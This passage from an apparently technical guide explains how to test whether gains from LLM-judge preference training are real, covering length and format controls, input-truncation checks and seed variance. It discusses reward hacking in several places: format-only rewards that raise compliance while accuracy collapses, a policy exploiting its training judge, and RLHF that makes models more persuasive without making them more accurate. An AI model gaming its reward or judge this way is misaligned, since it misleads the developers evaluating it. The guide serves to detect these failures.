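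One of the two solutions they describe is to collect trusted labels for a few answers and check whether the correction brings the ranking closer to them. With ten or more labels, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, though they can say only that the true error rate is 6% or less. For a trained small model, the blind human sample can serve as the trusted labels. If people's choices match the raw win rate better than the adjusted one, the extra length was probably useful.

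The other way is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. If the rewriting doesn't change the content, any difference in the judge's verdicts must come from form. Relying on that condition is a weakness of this test and of the rewrite test in the section on layout. A developer could shorten the trained model's answers without dropping any claims, then compare the short versions with the starting model's answers.

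Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, give some reason to expect that longer answers often contain more content. GPT-4's more detailed answers beat its ordinary ones, but repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate. They propose comparing answers only with references of similar length. On that measure, preference training still improved models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but by less than on the ordinary win rate.

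### Two controls for form

A regression can adjust for the length and layout of answers after they have been scored. A developer can also reproduce the trained model's length and layout without training on the judge's rewards, then measure how much of the gain this produces.

The easier control is the starting model with a prompt that asks for the trained model's style, such as "write about 400 words, with headings and a short conclusion". Dubois and colleagues' detailed prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. A prompt by Hu and colleagues that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised it to 70.16%. A trained model that wins 65% of its comparisons with its starting model may therefore have gained no more from training than it would have from a sentence in the prompt.

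The most useful comparison is between the trained model and the prompted starting model, since their answers should be about equally long. The developer has to check the lengths, because small models, such as Qwen3-4B in the CHERRL experiment, don't always follow style instructions. The prompted model may also add useful facts when asked for detail, so this comparison measures what training achieved beyond prompting, but doesn't prove that the improvement prompting also produces lacks substance.

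The second control is another training run with the same starting model, prompts and number of steps, but with a reward for form alone. A program could reward answers for matching the judge-trained model's answers in length and number of headings. If the resulting model does as well as the judge-trained model on the held-out tests, the judge's scoring of content added nothing the tests can detect. Singhal and colleagues used a control of this kind, with a reward for length alone.

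In the small open experiment's format-only run, the developer asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to put its final answer between two tags. The model generated its answers by sampling tokens, and "accuracy" in the table is the share of answers whose last number is correct.

| Reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags present | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the answer | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
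| 70% correct number, 30% tags | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

By the end of training with the format-only reward, the model used the tags in every answer but almost never gave the right number. Accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 by step 20. Each row is a single run with 50 test problems, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

In another run, both the reward and the test score were based only on the number between the tags. The test score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of answers that used the tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. If the tagged answers had been right as often as at the start (24% of the time), the increase in tag use alone would have raised the score to 0.213. About two thirds of the apparent gain in mathematics therefore came from using the tags more often.

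Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, got a very different result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised in mathematics. Their format reward gave 1 point to any answer that followed the conventions of a mathematical solution, right or wrong. For the first 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast as it did with a reward for correct answers, and those steps produced about 85% of the total gain. The table gives the final average over three mathematics tests.

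| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.6% |
| Correct answer | 53.0% |
| Format only | 51.6% |
| Format and length | 56.8% |

The format-only run achieved 91% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The format-and-length run's lead is less secure, because more than half of it comes from two extra problems on AIME 2024. Xin and colleagues attribute the results to the model already being able to solve the problems but presenting its answers badly. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model solved 94.0% of MATH500 problems, as many as the format-only model.

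The two experiments differ in the model, the format and the amount of training, so they don't show which difference mattered. They do show why a form-only run is worth doing, because its effect can range from ruinous to nearly the whole gain, and nobody can predict which it will be.

### Checking what the policy and the scorer received

All these comparisons can mislead if the training software has cut out part of the prompts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. In one task, the model answered two-choice questions about a long story and argued for its answer. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) re-examined the code and repeated part of the work.

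The software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scorer received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The first sign of trouble was that the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

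The ICLR Blogposts team then gave both the policy and the scorer the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

When the team restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward went up, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also explain some of the difference. The team repeated only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human readers. The original researchers defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often can't check a long source either. This is true of some real evaluations, but their paper did not mention these limits, and most readers would have assumed the result was about ordinary training.

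The same faults could easily occur in training with an LLM judge, and a developer can look for them in an afternoon:

1. Save the exact text that reaches the policy and the judge for 50 random examples, and read it.
2. Add a marker to the end of each prompt and count how many markers survive truncation. The re-analysis used this method on the original paper's programming task and found that the software had cut roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.
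3. Count how many answers reach the token limit.
4. Give the judge the wrong source document for some answers. If its scores hardly change, it isn't using the source.
5. Tabulate the answers to multiple-choice or yes/no questions. A policy that nearly always gives the same one has probably learned nothing about the content.

### Uncertainty over prompts and over training runs

A different set of prompts would have given a somewhat different win rate. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% interval is roughly

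$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 60% ± 5 points for 400 prompts and ± 10 points for 100. For scores, the developer can subtract the starting model's score from the trained model's on each prompt and compute the interval from those differences. This usually gives a narrower interval than treating the two sets of answers as unrelated, because a hard prompt lowers both scores. Several answers to one prompt don't count as several prompts, so the developer should average them first.

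This interval describes one trained model. Another run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers, would produce another model, and no number of test prompts shows how different it would be. Yu's four GRPO runs with one setup differed by almost 25 points in accuracy. If $K$ runs all use the same $n$ prompts, the variance of their average result is roughly

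$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{n}$$

Suppose that win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that 400 prompts add an error of 2.4 points. One run then has a total error of 4.7 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 4.1, while three runs with the original 400 prompts would reduce it to 3.4.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* repeated its main Qwen3-4B comparison with three seeds. Without length control, the three models averaged 31.9, 32.6 and 31.7 over the three tests, compared with 20.5 for the starting model. Three runs are plenty to confirm a gain that large, but too few to tell whether the version with length control, which scored 32.3, is better than the average of 32.0 without it. Length control also cut output by a third with no visible loss in score, which matters more to a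 developer paying for tokens.

Repeating runs takes a lot of compute. In the same study, a run with a reward model took 160 to 240 GPU-hours and a run with an LLM judge took about 768, which helps explain why so many published comparisons use only one run. A developer who can do only one run should at least treat small differences as unresolved. Even three runs would not reliably catch a failure as rare as the one Su found.

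### Matching results to decisions

It is best to define success in writing before training, because almost every run improves at least one measure. When the measures conflict, the blind readers' verdict and the fact check should count most.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge, fact check and blind readers all favour the trained model, even over the prompted starting model, and the runs agree | Training succeeded | Keep the model, and repeat the checks on real requests |
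| Raw win rate is up, adjusted rate is near 50%, and the prompted starting model does as well | Mostly a change of form | Use the prompt instead, or retrain with length control |
| Raw win rate is up and adjusted rate is near 50%, but readers prefer the longer answers and the extra claims are correct | Real improvement that needed more words | Keep the model, and test whether shorter answers preserve the gain |
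| Training judge's scores rise while the held-out judge's stay flat or fall | The policy is exploiting the training judge | Return to an earlier checkpoint, using the exploitation rate or self-internalization gap to choose it, and change the judge |
| Both judges' scores rise while factual accuracy falls | The judges share a weakness | Reject the model, read the answers that won, and run the rewrite test |
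| A form-only run gains about as much | The judge's view of content added little | Teach the format with SFT or a prompt |
| Facts hold up, but answers lose a required format or language | Partial success | Add a program check to the reward, or restore the convention by distillation |
| Accuracy stays at chance, or one answer dominates | Probably a fault in the inputs | Read the exact text that the policy and judge received |
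| Separate runs disagree about the direction of the change | Unresolved | Train more runs before choosing a model |
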